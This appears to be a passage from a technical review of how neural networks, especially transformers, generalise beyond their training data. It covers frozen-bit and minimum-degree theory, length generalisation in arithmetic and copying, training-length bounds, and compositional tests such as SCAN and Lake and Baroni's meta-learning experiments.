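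| Encoding of each letter | Ratings of YY and ZZ compared with YZ and ZY |
|---|---|
| One-hot: one of 26 units on | No clear difference |
| Haar: 26 random numbers, with all letters at right angles to one another | No clear difference |
| Three randomly chosen units on, out of 26 | Higher on average, but not reliably right |

In the third encoding, Y shares units with letters that appear in training, so what the network learns about those units probably carries over to Y. McClelland and Plaut made a similar argument about overlapping representations in 1999.

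Jeff Mitchell and Bowers's syllable network succeeded despite using one-hot encoding because it does not meet the first condition. In its grid, YY puts two 1s in one row, while YZ puts them in separate rows, so swapping Y and Z only in second place changes the pattern the weights receive. Swapping them in both places would make no difference to this network, but that only turns YY into ZZ, which should get the same rating anyway.

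### Frozen bits and the lowest-degree fit

The invariance theorem shows that a network cannot tell certain inputs apart, but not what it will answer. For a frozen bit, later work predicts the answer as well. It uses +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, because every function of such bits is then a sum of products of bits. The majority vote of three voters, for example, is

$$\tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$$

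The degree of a product is the number of bits in it, so this function has degree 3.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, kept one bit at +1 throughout training and let it vary in the test. They predicted the error from the Boolean influence of the frozen bit, which is the probability that flipping this bit in a random input changes the right answer. If the function $f$ has coefficients $\hat f(T)$, where $T$ is the set of bits in a product, the influence of bit $k$ is

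$$\mathrm{Inf}_k(f) = \sum_{T\,\ni\,k} \hat f(T)^2$$

Their example has four bits. If $x_1$ is +1, the answer is $x_2x_3$, and if $x_1$ is −1, the answer is $x_3x_4$. When $x_2$ is always +1 in training, the first case reduces to $x_3$. A network that learns this version makes mistakes when $x_2$ is −1 and $x_1$ is +1. Flipping $x_2$ changes the right answer whenever $x_1$ is +1, which is half of all inputs, so the influence of $x_2$ is 1/2. That equals the network's error, defined as half the mean squared error.

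Abbe et al. (2022) studied networks that learn a Boolean function from examples in which one input bit is frozen, and are then tested on inputs where that bit varies. They hypothesized that gradient training prefers low-degree polynomials that fit the training data, which leave out the frozen bit. The test error should then be about equal to the bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping it changes the function's output. They proved this for linear models. In experiments, the errors of fully connected networks and transformers were close to the influence.

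A learner that looked for the shortest description might instead recover the original four-bit function, because that function multiplies two neighbouring bits for both values of $x_1$, whereas the version without $x_2$ does so only when $x_1$ is −1. This would be global structure in Jeff Mitchell's sense, since what holds for one pair of bits would determine the answer for the other.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues made the hypothesis precise in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2024), which extends a 2023 paper. For each function that fits the training data, they add up the squared coefficients at each degree. They compare these sums between functions, starting at the highest degree and moving down only to break ties. The function that is smallest in this comparison is the minimum-degree interpolator, and there is always exactly one.

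Suppose $x_1$ is frozen at +1 and the right function is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$. Both $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and $x_2 + x_3x_4$ fit the data and have degree 2. The second is the minimum-degree interpolator because it has only one product of two bits.

Abbe and colleagues proved that two kinds of linear network and the random features model learn this function or come close to it. In the random features model, the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and training changes only the output weights. The proofs assume that the right answer depends on only a few of the input variables, and that training covers every input in the seen region, so more examples from that region cannot help. The evidence for transformers in which every position can draw on every other is experimental. The preference for this function is weaker with very large training steps and in some other kinds of network.

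Marcus's result follows if the learner prefers the lowest-degree function that fits its examples. If we write the digit 0 as +1 and the digit 1 as −1, the right rule for the fifth output is $x_5$, which has degree 1. On even numbers $x_5$ is always +1, so the constant 1 fits just as well and has degree 0. The learner therefore picks the constant and writes 0 at the end of every number. The other four outputs do not depend on $x_5$, so they stay correct, and the learner answers 11110 when given 11111.

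This derivation assumes that the network can produce a constant. Jeff Mitchell's FLIP network had no constant term, so it had to copy the frozen bit instead, and it got the odd numbers right. A preference for small weights would lead to a third result, $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12x_5$, which gives equal weight to the constant and the frozen bit. For an odd number this is 0, halfway between the two possible digits.

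### Exceptions to the minimum-degree rule

The rule is less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, considered multiplying two whole numbers when at least one of them is 1 in every training example. On these examples $x_1x_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which has a lower degree. But for 2 and 3, the lower-degree formula gives 4 instead of 6.

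Random features models provably learn a function of the lowest degree that fits the training data if their random weights are very small, or if the numbers are encoded as evenly spaced points on a circle. Otherwise they may not. In experiments, some transformers learned such a function and others learned a more complicated one.

Pushkin and colleagues also describe a model that uses a frozen input for no apparent reason. The right answer is always 1, and the first input is always 1 in training. A random features model with a quadratic hidden function approaches

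$$f(x) = \tfrac25\,x_1 + \tfrac35$$

This is correct when $x_1$ is 1, but it gives 0.2 when $x_1$ is −1. The argument about the copying puzzle therefore does not automatically apply to tasks whose inputs have three or more values. The exception is not encouraging, though, because using the frozen input makes this model wrong.

In another exception, a transformer used frozen inputs correctly. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained a small transformer to output 1 if all 20 input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Half of the training inputs were all 1s. The rest had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test inputs, any 0 was among those last five.

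The minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on bits that never change, so it would always output 1 and be right on half of the test inputs. The transformer, which had no pretraining and no components designed for the task, was right on all of them. Training drew more than a million examples from only 16 possible inputs: the one with all 1s, and one for each position of the 0.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by what is simple for a transformer to compute. A single attention layer, which lets one position use information from others, can search the whole input for a 0. Ignoring the last five positions would add complexity without improving the fit. They add that fully connected networks do not behave this way. Unlike a fully connected network, a transformer shares its weights across positions, as Jeff Mitchell's convolutional network does.

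This is stronger evidence against Marcus's general claim than a network built for one puzzle, because transformers are a standard architecture. But the success still depends on the network's bias matching the task. If the right rule had been "output 1 if the first 15 bits are all 1", the training examples and their labels would have been the same, and the transformer would have been wrong whenever one of the last five bits was 0.

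Zhou and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the earlier work, since neither theory claims to cover every case. In their transformer, unlike the one in the 2023 experiments, each position could draw only on earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues later found that the preference for low degree can fade in transformers of this type. Zhou and colleagues went on to use their idea of simplicity to predict when transformers handle inputs longer than those in training.

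Designers can also change a transformer's bias deliberately. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) added a mask to the attention layer. The mask is a grid of numbers that makes some positions draw more on certain others. They set its starting pattern by hand for each task, and training could then adjust it.

One task was parity, the product of two bits, with one of the four combinations missing from training. If the missing combination is −1 and −1, the lowest-degree fit is again $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. On that combination it gives −3, which has the wrong sign because the right answer is +1. The ordinary transformer got every unseen case wrong, as this fit predicts.

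| Task | Ordinary transformer, unseen cases | With the mask, unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three bits | 60% | 100% |
| Cyclic products of three bits | 4% | 99% |

On a fourth task, which had numerical answers, the mask reduced the loss on unseen cases from about 15 to 5.4.

The location of the pattern also mattered. Ma and colleagues put the same patterns into the starting values of the transformer's ordinary attention weights. On parity, training overwrote the pattern, so accuracy on the unseen cases stayed at 0%. Marcus's 1998 attempts at pretraining had a similar weakness, since later training can remove structure that exists only in the starting weights.

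The mask also reduced the number of examples needed for arithmetic, although these tests did not require extrapolation. After training on about 4,000 of the million possible additions of two three-digit numbers, the ordinary transformer got 1% of the remaining sums completely right, and the one with a mask got 60%. The mask for addition connects digits in the same column, so the designers had already built in how to line up the two numbers.

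## Experiments and theory on longer inputs than those trained on

Ma and colleagues' transformer added numbers of the same length as those it was trained on. A harder test, which researchers call length generalisation, is to train a network on short numbers and test it on long ones. The school procedure for addition is the same at every length: add the digits in a column, write down the last digit of the result and carry the rest. A network that has learned this procedure can add 100-digit numbers as well as 10-digit ones, but one that has learned a separate rule for each column has no rules for the extra columns in longer numbers.

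The test also makes extrapolation easy to define. In *Logical Tasks for Measuring Extrapolation and Rule Comprehension*, Fujisawa and Kanai (2022) count a number as outside the training region if it has at least $N+1$ digits, where $N$ is the length of the longest training number. Only the number of columns is new, since all the digits appear in training.

### Lining up the digits

Early results were poor. Fujisawa and Kanai wrote that networks needed a couple of million examples to learn to add and subtract, and still did badly on longer numbers. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) describe a 2021 study of networks with 50 million to 3 billion weights. None could add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit addition. Training on 30-digit addition generalized to 60 digits, but past a certain point more examples made little difference.

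Much of the trouble came from how transformers track position. A transformer uses a position encoding, a set of numbers marking where each token is. In an absolute encoding, every position has its own code. Positions beyond the longest training example have codes that training never adjusts, like the weights on the last digit in Marcus's puzzle. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) points out that a network with absolute encodings has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. In its experiments, transformers trained on numbers of up to five digits added such numbers perfectly. With absolute encodings, they failed on anything longer. With relative encodings, which record only how far apart two tokens are, they generalized to somewhat longer numbers.

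*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) shows that a network with absolute encodings, when trained on $n$-digit numbers, instead learns to ignore every digit beyond the $n$-th. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. For example, a network trained on four-digit numbers would add 12,345 and 6 by dropping the leading 1, getting 2,351 instead of 12,351. If $p$ is 100, the remainder is 51 either way, but if $p$ is 7, the network answers 6 when the right answer is 3. In the experiments, networks were perfect at every tested length when $p$ was 50, 100 or 200. A perfect score on longer inputs can therefore come from a rule that ignores the extra digits.

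Designers can help a network add numbers longer than those it was trained on by labelling each digit according to its column. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) gave all the units digits one label, all the tens digits another, and so on. They trained on 20 million sums of numbers with at most 20 digits. The labels in each training batch started at a random value between 1 and 100, so training covered labels up to about 120, including those needed for 100-digit sums. This is what Thomas Dietterich meant by interpolation in a suitable representation, and McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot go beyond the labels used in training. *Position Coupling* (2024) also links the digits in a column, and it needs only a one-layer transformer.

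Number format also matters. A transformer writes from left to right, so in the usual format it must write the leading digits before working out the carries that affect them. If it writes the units digit first, each new digit depends only on one column and the carry from the column before. Zhou and colleagues combined this reversed order with index hints, letters that mark the columns. With both changes, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = b1a9. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) compared many combinations of position encoding and number format and found that success depends heavily on both.

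| Source | Help given to the network | Longest numbers in training | Result on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* | Relative positions | 5 digits | 21.3% right at 20 digits |
| Zhou and colleagues | Index hints, answer reversed | About 40 digits | Most runs perfect at 50 digits |
| *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* | Best mix of encoding and format | 40 digits | Over 98% at 100 digits |
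| McLeish and colleagues | Column labels | 20 digits | Up to 99% at 100 digits |
| *Position Coupling* | Column labels | 30 digits | Succeeds up to 200 digits |

McLeish and colleagues report that the method behind the 98% result could score 0% at 90 digits with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. They average their own results over three runs.

In these experiments the networks learned to add digits and carry from the task's own data, but their designers had largely solved the problem of lining up the columns. Fujisawa and Kanai warn that with enough built-in knowledge of this kind, the developers, not the system, are solving the task. The networks also did not learn from few examples. Zhou and colleagues trained their addition networks on about 1.9 million windows of text, each containing several new sums.

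### A programming language for transformers

Zhou and colleagues, whose transformer recognised rows of 1s, also asked which tasks a standard transformer can extend to longer inputs. To answer this, they used RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A RASP-L program can apply the same operation at every position and, from each position, look up earlier ones that meet a condition. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also allows very little arithmetic with positions. A program can compare two positions or move one step along, but it cannot compute the midpoint of the input.

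According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
3. The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The underlying idea is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their examples. This would be an inductive bias toward short programs, similar to the bias toward low-degree polynomials in Abbe and colleagues' earlier theory.

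Allowing repeated symbols turns copying from an easy task into a hard one. If the input is "a c d b" and the network has already written "a c", it can look up "c" in the input and write the symbol that follows, "d". This method takes a few lines of RASP-L and works at any length. But if the input is "a b a a b" and the network has written "a b a", looking up "a" does not determine the next symbol, because "a" occurs three times in the input, followed once by "a" and twice by "b". The network has to find the fourth symbol by its position, which requires arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow.

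The experiments matched this prediction. Transformers trained to copy up to 40 unrepeated symbols copied 50 perfectly. When there were only two possible symbols, they failed on inputs longer than those in training. Both versions trained the transformers from scratch on more than 12 million windows of text. The two-symbol version is Marcus's copying task with longer numbers, a task that Jeff Mitchell's convolutional network solves at any length.

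Counting illustrates the condition about variety. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A short program can do this by adding one to the last number until it reaches the endpoint. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150. The training sequences could start anywhere in the range, so every step, such as from 97 to 98, could occur in training. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalise at all, because a rule about when to stop can then rely on that length.

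Zhou and colleagues also gave the trained counting networks random strings of numbers. The networks nearly always added one to the last number, whatever came before it, as the program would. Their mistakes on long sequences came mostly from stopping too early. These results are better evidence that the networks learned a procedure than accuracy alone, but they do not show how the weights implement it.

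The conjecture also explains when written-out steps help and when they hurt. In the parity task, the network must determine whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. The natural method goes through the string bit by bit, which requires a loop. Without intermediate steps, the transformers could not even fit their training examples. Zhou and colleagues then trained them to write a scratchpad, which recorded the running answer after each 1. Each step now had a short program, and after training on up to 40 bits, every run was perfect at 50. But a scratchpad made the results worse for finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a task that already has a short program.

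Using the conjecture requires finding the program, and no practical method is known for finding the shortest one. Zhou and colleagues also cannot predict how far beyond the training length a network will succeed. Later researchers proved part of the conjecture for C-RASP, a more formal relative of the language that works by counting earlier symbols. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP and six other theories with trained networks, and none of them explained all the results. For example, small transformers learned a task that C-RASP classed as hard, and they handled longer inputs. In this task, the network looks up a symbol, then looks up what follows it, repeating this for several rounds.

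Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were right more often than predictions of success. Predictions of success often rest on hand-written solutions that training may not find. The researchers also found that different tasks needed different position encodings, which current theory does not explain.

### Tasks without partial clues

Some tasks defeat training before length becomes an issue. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, explain this with a measure called globality. It is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must look at together before they give any useful information about the answer. The learner also gets a free tally of how often each token occurs. In symbols, it is the size of the smallest set $S$ of positions for which

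$$I\bigl(X[S],\hat P_X;\,Y\bigr)\;\ge\; n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X[S]$ stands for the tokens at those positions, $\hat P_X$ for the tally, $Y$ for the answer and $n$ for the length of the input. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the tokens and the tally reveal about the answer.

Their main example is the cycle task. The input is a scrambled list of links between points, which form either one large ring of $2n$ points or two separate rings of $n$ points. The network must predict whether two given points are connected. If $n$ is 4, the choice is between an octagon and two squares. Any three links look the same in both cases, but four links can form a square. The globality is therefore at least $n$.

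A transformer with 10 million weights, trained from scratch, failed to learn the task for $n = 7$ in 100,000 steps of 512 fresh examples each, about 51 million examples in total. A deep enough transformer can compute the answer, so the difficulty is in learning it. As long as the network combines only a few links at a time, nothing it computes predicts the answer better than a coin toss, so no small change in the weights lowers the loss noticeably.

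Abbe and colleagues proved this for a variant with one ring or three, under idealised assumptions about the network and its training. They consider many relabelled versions of the task that share the same inputs. The right answers for two randomly chosen versions are almost uncorrelated, so no single function can match many of them, and the gradient carries almost no information about which version is the right one. They conjecture, but have not proved, the general claim that a transformer can efficiently get better than chance at a task only if the task's globality stays constant as the inputs grow.

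A model can score well on a test without having learned the task. On random networks of 24 points and 24 links, a transformer reached about 80% accuracy at telling whether one point leads to another. Abbe and colleagues then gave it new cases built from rings, where it always answered "connected" and scored 50%. The transformer had learned a shortcut based on points with no outgoing link, instead of following the links. Such points lead nowhere, and a rule based on them is about 82% accurate on the random networks.

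The choice of training examples matters. The network learned nothing in 100,000 steps when trained only on rings of size 7, but when the researchers mixed rings of sizes 2 to 7, it began to improve on size 7 within 30,000 steps. Smaller rings give clues that need fewer links.

Scratchpads lower the globality more effectively. To find the product of $k$ bits, each +1 or −1, the network can write

$$y_1 = x_1,\qquad y_i = y_{i-1}\,x_i$$

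Each new entry depends on only two earlier tokens, so the globality falls from $k$ to 2. For the cycle task, the network can write down each point in order around the ring. Someone has to specify these steps and include them in the training examples. Abbe and colleagues proved that, in their three-ring variant, giving the network room for notes without showing it what to write does not overcome the barrier.

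Even with the right steps, the network may not learn to take more of them. After training on walks of 6 steps, the transformer failed on walks of 12, although the number of points was the same. Abbe and colleagues' remedy is an inductive scratchpad. It hides all the notes except the latest state, $s_{i-1}$, and renumbers the positions, so that the network only has to learn one function $g$:

$$s_i = g(Q,\,s_{i-1})$$

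where $Q$ is the question. The twelfth step then has the same form as the second. This is a kind of weight sharing across steps. The network now managed the longer walks. With suitable scratchpads, others went from 30 bits to between 50 and 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to 18 on addition. A less natural way of writing the sums took addition from 4 digits to 26.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a similar separation for Sudoku. Its networks reason in segments of roughly constant length, but the total reasoning can be orders of magnitude longer in the test than in training. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than length generalisation, where large jumps are still hard to achieve reliably even with careful tuning.

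### How long the training examples must be

Several theorems give a training length beyond which success on longer inputs is guaranteed. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, provide the first such figures for transformers with one or two layers. Suppose a network's answer depends only on the proportions of the symbols in its input. A string of 600 a's and 300 b's then gets the same answer as "aab". More generally, let $f$ be the right function and $g$ the learned one. For every long string $x$, Izzo and colleagues construct a short string $z$ that both functions treat in nearly the same way. If $f$ and $g$ agree on all short strings, then

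$$f(x)\approx f(z)\approx g(z)\approx g(x)$$

The required training length grows with the number of different symbols, the size of the weights and the accuracy wanted. For a one-layer transformer, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples this length, though there is also a minimum length that depends on numerical precision. In experiments with small transformers, the error levelled off as test strings grew longer, and it levelled off at a lower value when the training strings were longer.

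Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate such a figure for transformers in general. They ask how long the examples must be to distinguish any two different C-RASP programs of a given size, and show that an upper limit cannot be computed for programs of depth two. The proof turns an equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts only strings encoding a solution. If the equation has a solution, distinguishing this program from one that always rejects requires a string long enough to encode it. A 1970 theorem implies that no algorithm can calculate in advance how long that string might have to be. This does not contradict the two-layer result of Izzo and colleagues, who restrict the networks further and allow a small error.

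The impossibility applies to transformers whose attention becomes more precise as the input grows. Real computers, however, store numbers with fixed precision. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues proved that strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough to distinguish different programs, and that in the worst case at least one string of that length is necessary. If all the examples are shorter, two different programs can agree on every one of them, just as the polynomial matched the sine on the training range.

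These results assume that the learner sees every string up to the chosen length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) also accounts for the number of examples. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. Strings shorter than 15 letters never do. Only about 3 in a million random strings of 15 letters do, compared with about 60% of random strings of 50 letters. A few long strings can therefore be more informative than a great many short ones.

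Their general bound is for $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, drawn from an alphabet of $s$ symbols. With high probability, the error on longer strings is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a(K)},\qquad a(K)=\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Bin}(K,\tfrac1s)\ge C\bigr)$$

$B$ grows with the size of the network and of the smaller network that would suffice for the task. $C$ is the threshold length, and $a(K)$ is the chance of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries that each succeed with probability $1/s$. When $K$ is less than $C$, $a(K)$ is 0, and no number of examples gives a guarantee. With two symbols and a threshold of 10, $a(10)$ is 1/1,024 and $a(20)$ is about 0.59. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the number of strings required by a factor of about 600, and the total number of symbols by a factor of about 300.

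The theorem covers learners such as one that picks random weights until they fit every example and one that may choose any weights that fit, but it does not describe gradient training. Henry and colleagues therefore trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks, including the one with the alphabet, and tested them on strings five times longer than the training strings. Longer training strings again greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The researchers counted only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the experiments do not show how often training achieves this. The constants in the bound are too large to give a realistic estimate of how many examples an actual network needs, and the theory leaves out position encodings, which made a large difference to addition.

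The bounds also don't account for how long training lasts. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) found that if language models are trained for too long, they get worse at handling texts longer than those they were trained on. With weight decay, which pulls the weights towards 0, performance on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, it peaked higher, at 44,000 steps. Dropout substantially reduced the decline, although it could not help with the frozen digit in the copying puzzle.

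## Experiments on recombining known parts

Longer inputs test whether a network can repeat a familiar step more often than it did in training. Other experiments test compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, anyone who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "walk and dax". Marcus's 1998 network lacked this ability, as its failure with "blicket" showed.

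### A verb learned on its own

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. The commands use only 13 words, and the sequences use six actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
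| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks from scratch, showing each one 100,000 commands drawn with repetition from a training set. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. With only 840 different training commands, accuracy on new commands was still 93%, but it fell to 54% with 420 and about 5% with 210. The new commands were similar to the training commands, since even the set of 420 contained every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after".

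In a harder version, the training set contained all the commands for the other verbs but "jump" only as a one-word command. The test used "jump" in combinations. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, and the best one got 1.2% right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3% right. The networks did better on "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurred in many other training answers, such as the one for "walk left", while JUMP occurred only by itself.

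Adding combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy gradually. Networks trained with eight such combinations got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, compared with 77.8% for 16 and 88.4% for 32. A learner that had the rule "to X twice, do X and then X again" would not need any of these examples. Even the successful "turn left" networks made errors that are hard to reconcile with such a rule. One correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

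SCAN's training data do not strictly determine the answers to its test commands. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov, 2021) points out that answering "jump twice" with a single JUMP is consistent with such data. SCAN therefore tests a network's inductive bias, as the copying puzzle does.

Other standard architectures have different biases. Dessì and Baroni (2019) tested a convolutional network in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, and Chaabouni and colleagues tested a transformer. Both teams also used a version of the task in which "around" and "right" each appear in training but never together.

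| Network | Random test commands | "Jump" in combinations | "Around right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 99.8% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Convolutional | 100% | 69.2% | 56.7% |
| Transformer | 100% | 3.4% | 97.6% |
| Transformer with two changes | 100% | 43.0% | 92.6% |

The two changes were a gate on the attention layers and a learned weighting by the distance between words, both inspired by convolutional networks. The networks' figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many settings and reported the one that did best on the test.

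Dessì and Baroni found that the convolutional network's errors were spread evenly over the command words, so its partial success did not come from learning some rules and missing others. It could carry out "jump left after walk" but not "jump left after run", although "walk" and "run" occur in exactly the same contexts.

By 2025 many methods had reached near-perfect accuracy on SCAN, according to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), but they relied on extra artificial training data or on drastic design changes that nobody had shown to work beyond such tests. For example, the system in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) scored 99.59% without training on SCAN's own examples, but users must give it a specification of SCAN's grammar. Researchers still use SCAN to compare training methods, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional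 Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

### Fourteen examples for people

Claims about how easily people do this had mostly rested on thought experiments like "dax". Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, gave 30 adults a small version of SCAN in an invented language, to limit the help they could get from English. The answers were rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour, and three worked as functions:

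| Word | What it does | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep | red red red |
| blicket | Puts the second colour between two copies of the first | wif blicket dax | green red green |
| kiki | Swaps what comes before it and after it | dax kiki lug | blue red |

Participants saw 14 examples in all, including only two for each function when they first learned it. One colour word, "zup", appeared only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. The examples stayed on the screen during the test, so participants did not have to remember them. A typical combination was "wif blicket dax kiki lug", in which "kiki" moves "lug" to the front, giving blue, green, red, green.

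People got 84.3% of the answers right for single functions, 76.0% for combinations of functions, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. These figures exclude participants who failed attention checks or did not master the examples. With everyone included, overall accuracy was 72.0%. Recurrent networks trained from scratch about 700 times on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5% right.

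People's errors showed clear patterns. In about a quarter of them, people replaced each word with one circle, as if "fep" were another colour word. In a similar share of the errors involving "kiki", they joined the two parts without swapping them.

To see where these habits came from, Lake and colleagues asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. Seventeen of them matched each word to one colour, never used the same colour for two words and kept the colours in the order of the words. Participants therefore had strong expectations about the language before they saw any examples of it. These expectations help people learn words like "dax" but mislead them about words like "kiki". The recurrent networks started from random weights, without such expectations, so the experiment compares learners with very different prior experience.

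Designers can also build expectations into a network. The 2019 paper *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* presents a method designed for tasks in which one word replaces another, and reports that the method outperformed people on part of this task.

### Practice on invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to give a network useful expectations through training alone. They used a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones:

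1. A program invents a language at random, with four colour words and three functions.
2. It writes up to 14 examples and 10 new instructions in that language.
3. The network receives the examples together with one of the instructions and produces an answer.
4. Back-propagation adjusts the weights according to the error.
5. The next episode uses another language, in which the same words mean something else.

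Because the meanings keep changing, the network cannot store them in its weights and must infer them from the examples in its input, which is in-context learning. Lake and Baroni trained the network on 100,000 such episodes, then froze the weights and gave it the 14 examples from the human experiment. The language in those examples had not occurred in training, even with different words or colours.

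In the best of ten training runs, the network got every new instruction right when it gave its most likely answer. People's answers vary, so for comparison Lake and Baroni also sampled the network's answers according to the probabilities it assigned them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Right answers longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave each word one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |
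| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The similarity in errors is less impressive because Lake and Baroni trained the network on imitations of human mistakes. These replaced the correct answers in a fifth of the training questions, a share chosen to match human accuracy. The network's accurate answers are better evidence, because a version trained only on correct answers also learned to follow the rules.

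Lake and Baroni applied the method to SCAN by shuffling the meanings of its words between episodes, so "walk" might mean RUN in one episode and LOOK in the next. They did the same with COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical forms.

| Test | Error of a plain transformer | Error after meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in combinations | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
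| COGS, known words in new roles | 6.08% | 0.87% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | | 100% |
| COGS, new sentence structures | | 100% |

Shuffling teaches the network that exchanging one verb for another changes the answer in a predictable way. Jeff Mitchell and Bowers had built a similar symmetry into the weights of their syllable network, but here the designers supplied it through the training data. Shuffling also puts the word "jump" and the action JUMP into longer sequences during training, which removes the main difficulty of the original test.

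The network got every question wrong on the two tests that required longer answers or new sentence structures, because exchanging words had given it no practice with either. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when the new task resembles the practice tasks, even if the questions within it differ from its examples. Marcus's boundary between inside and outside the training space now applies to whole tasks rather than single inputs. The network also cannot produce an output symbol that was absent from its training, which Marcus's copying problem with new words requires.

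### Does the practice count?

One objection is that 14 examples were enough only because the network had already trained on so many others. The 100,000 episodes contained up to 2.4 million examples and questions, and the network went through them 50 times. The program that generated the practice languages also used a template that fits the test language, with function words placed after or between the words they act on. If this practice counts as training on the task, the network did not learn the task from few examples.

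The network needed practice at using examples to work out what words meant, not just more data. Lake and Baroni trained the same kind of transformer on the 14 examples alone, and it got none of the new instructions right in ten runs. They also trained one on all the practice material first, but without the examples that explained each language, and its accuracy on the human task did not improve.

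Lake and Baroni reply that people also bring experience. Children learn new words more easily as they get older, and people need years of schooling to master mathematics, logic and programming. The human experiment supports this, because the adults had clear expectations about a language they had never seen. But adults do not acquire those expectations from thousands of puzzles made by one program, and Lake and Baroni accept that children could not learn this way. Their model represents what adults can do but does not explain how they learn to do it.

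This result still weakens Marcus's argument that people must have operations over variables from birth. An ordinary transformer trained by back-propagation learned to treat "zup" as something that any function could apply to, although its design included no operations over variables. It learned this from practice tasks designed for the purpose.

Ordinary text might provide similar practice. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Frege to ChatGPT* that the pretraining of large language models can work as a kind of meta-learning. If so, a language model's success with a few examples would also depend on earlier training, though on far more varied material.

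### More examples, more variety and larger models

Many tests of compositional generalisation use small training sets. *-CFQ* (2020) used questions about facts in a database to examine whether networks just need more data. Larger training sets kept reducing the errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every size tested.

Larger models did not reliably help in early work either. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who used pretrained language models to translate sentences into a formal language. When they trained the models further on the task, larger ones did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. When they put the examples in the input instead, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still did worse than smaller models with further training. These models are several generations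 old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the study shows that the effect of size can depend on how a model receives its examples.

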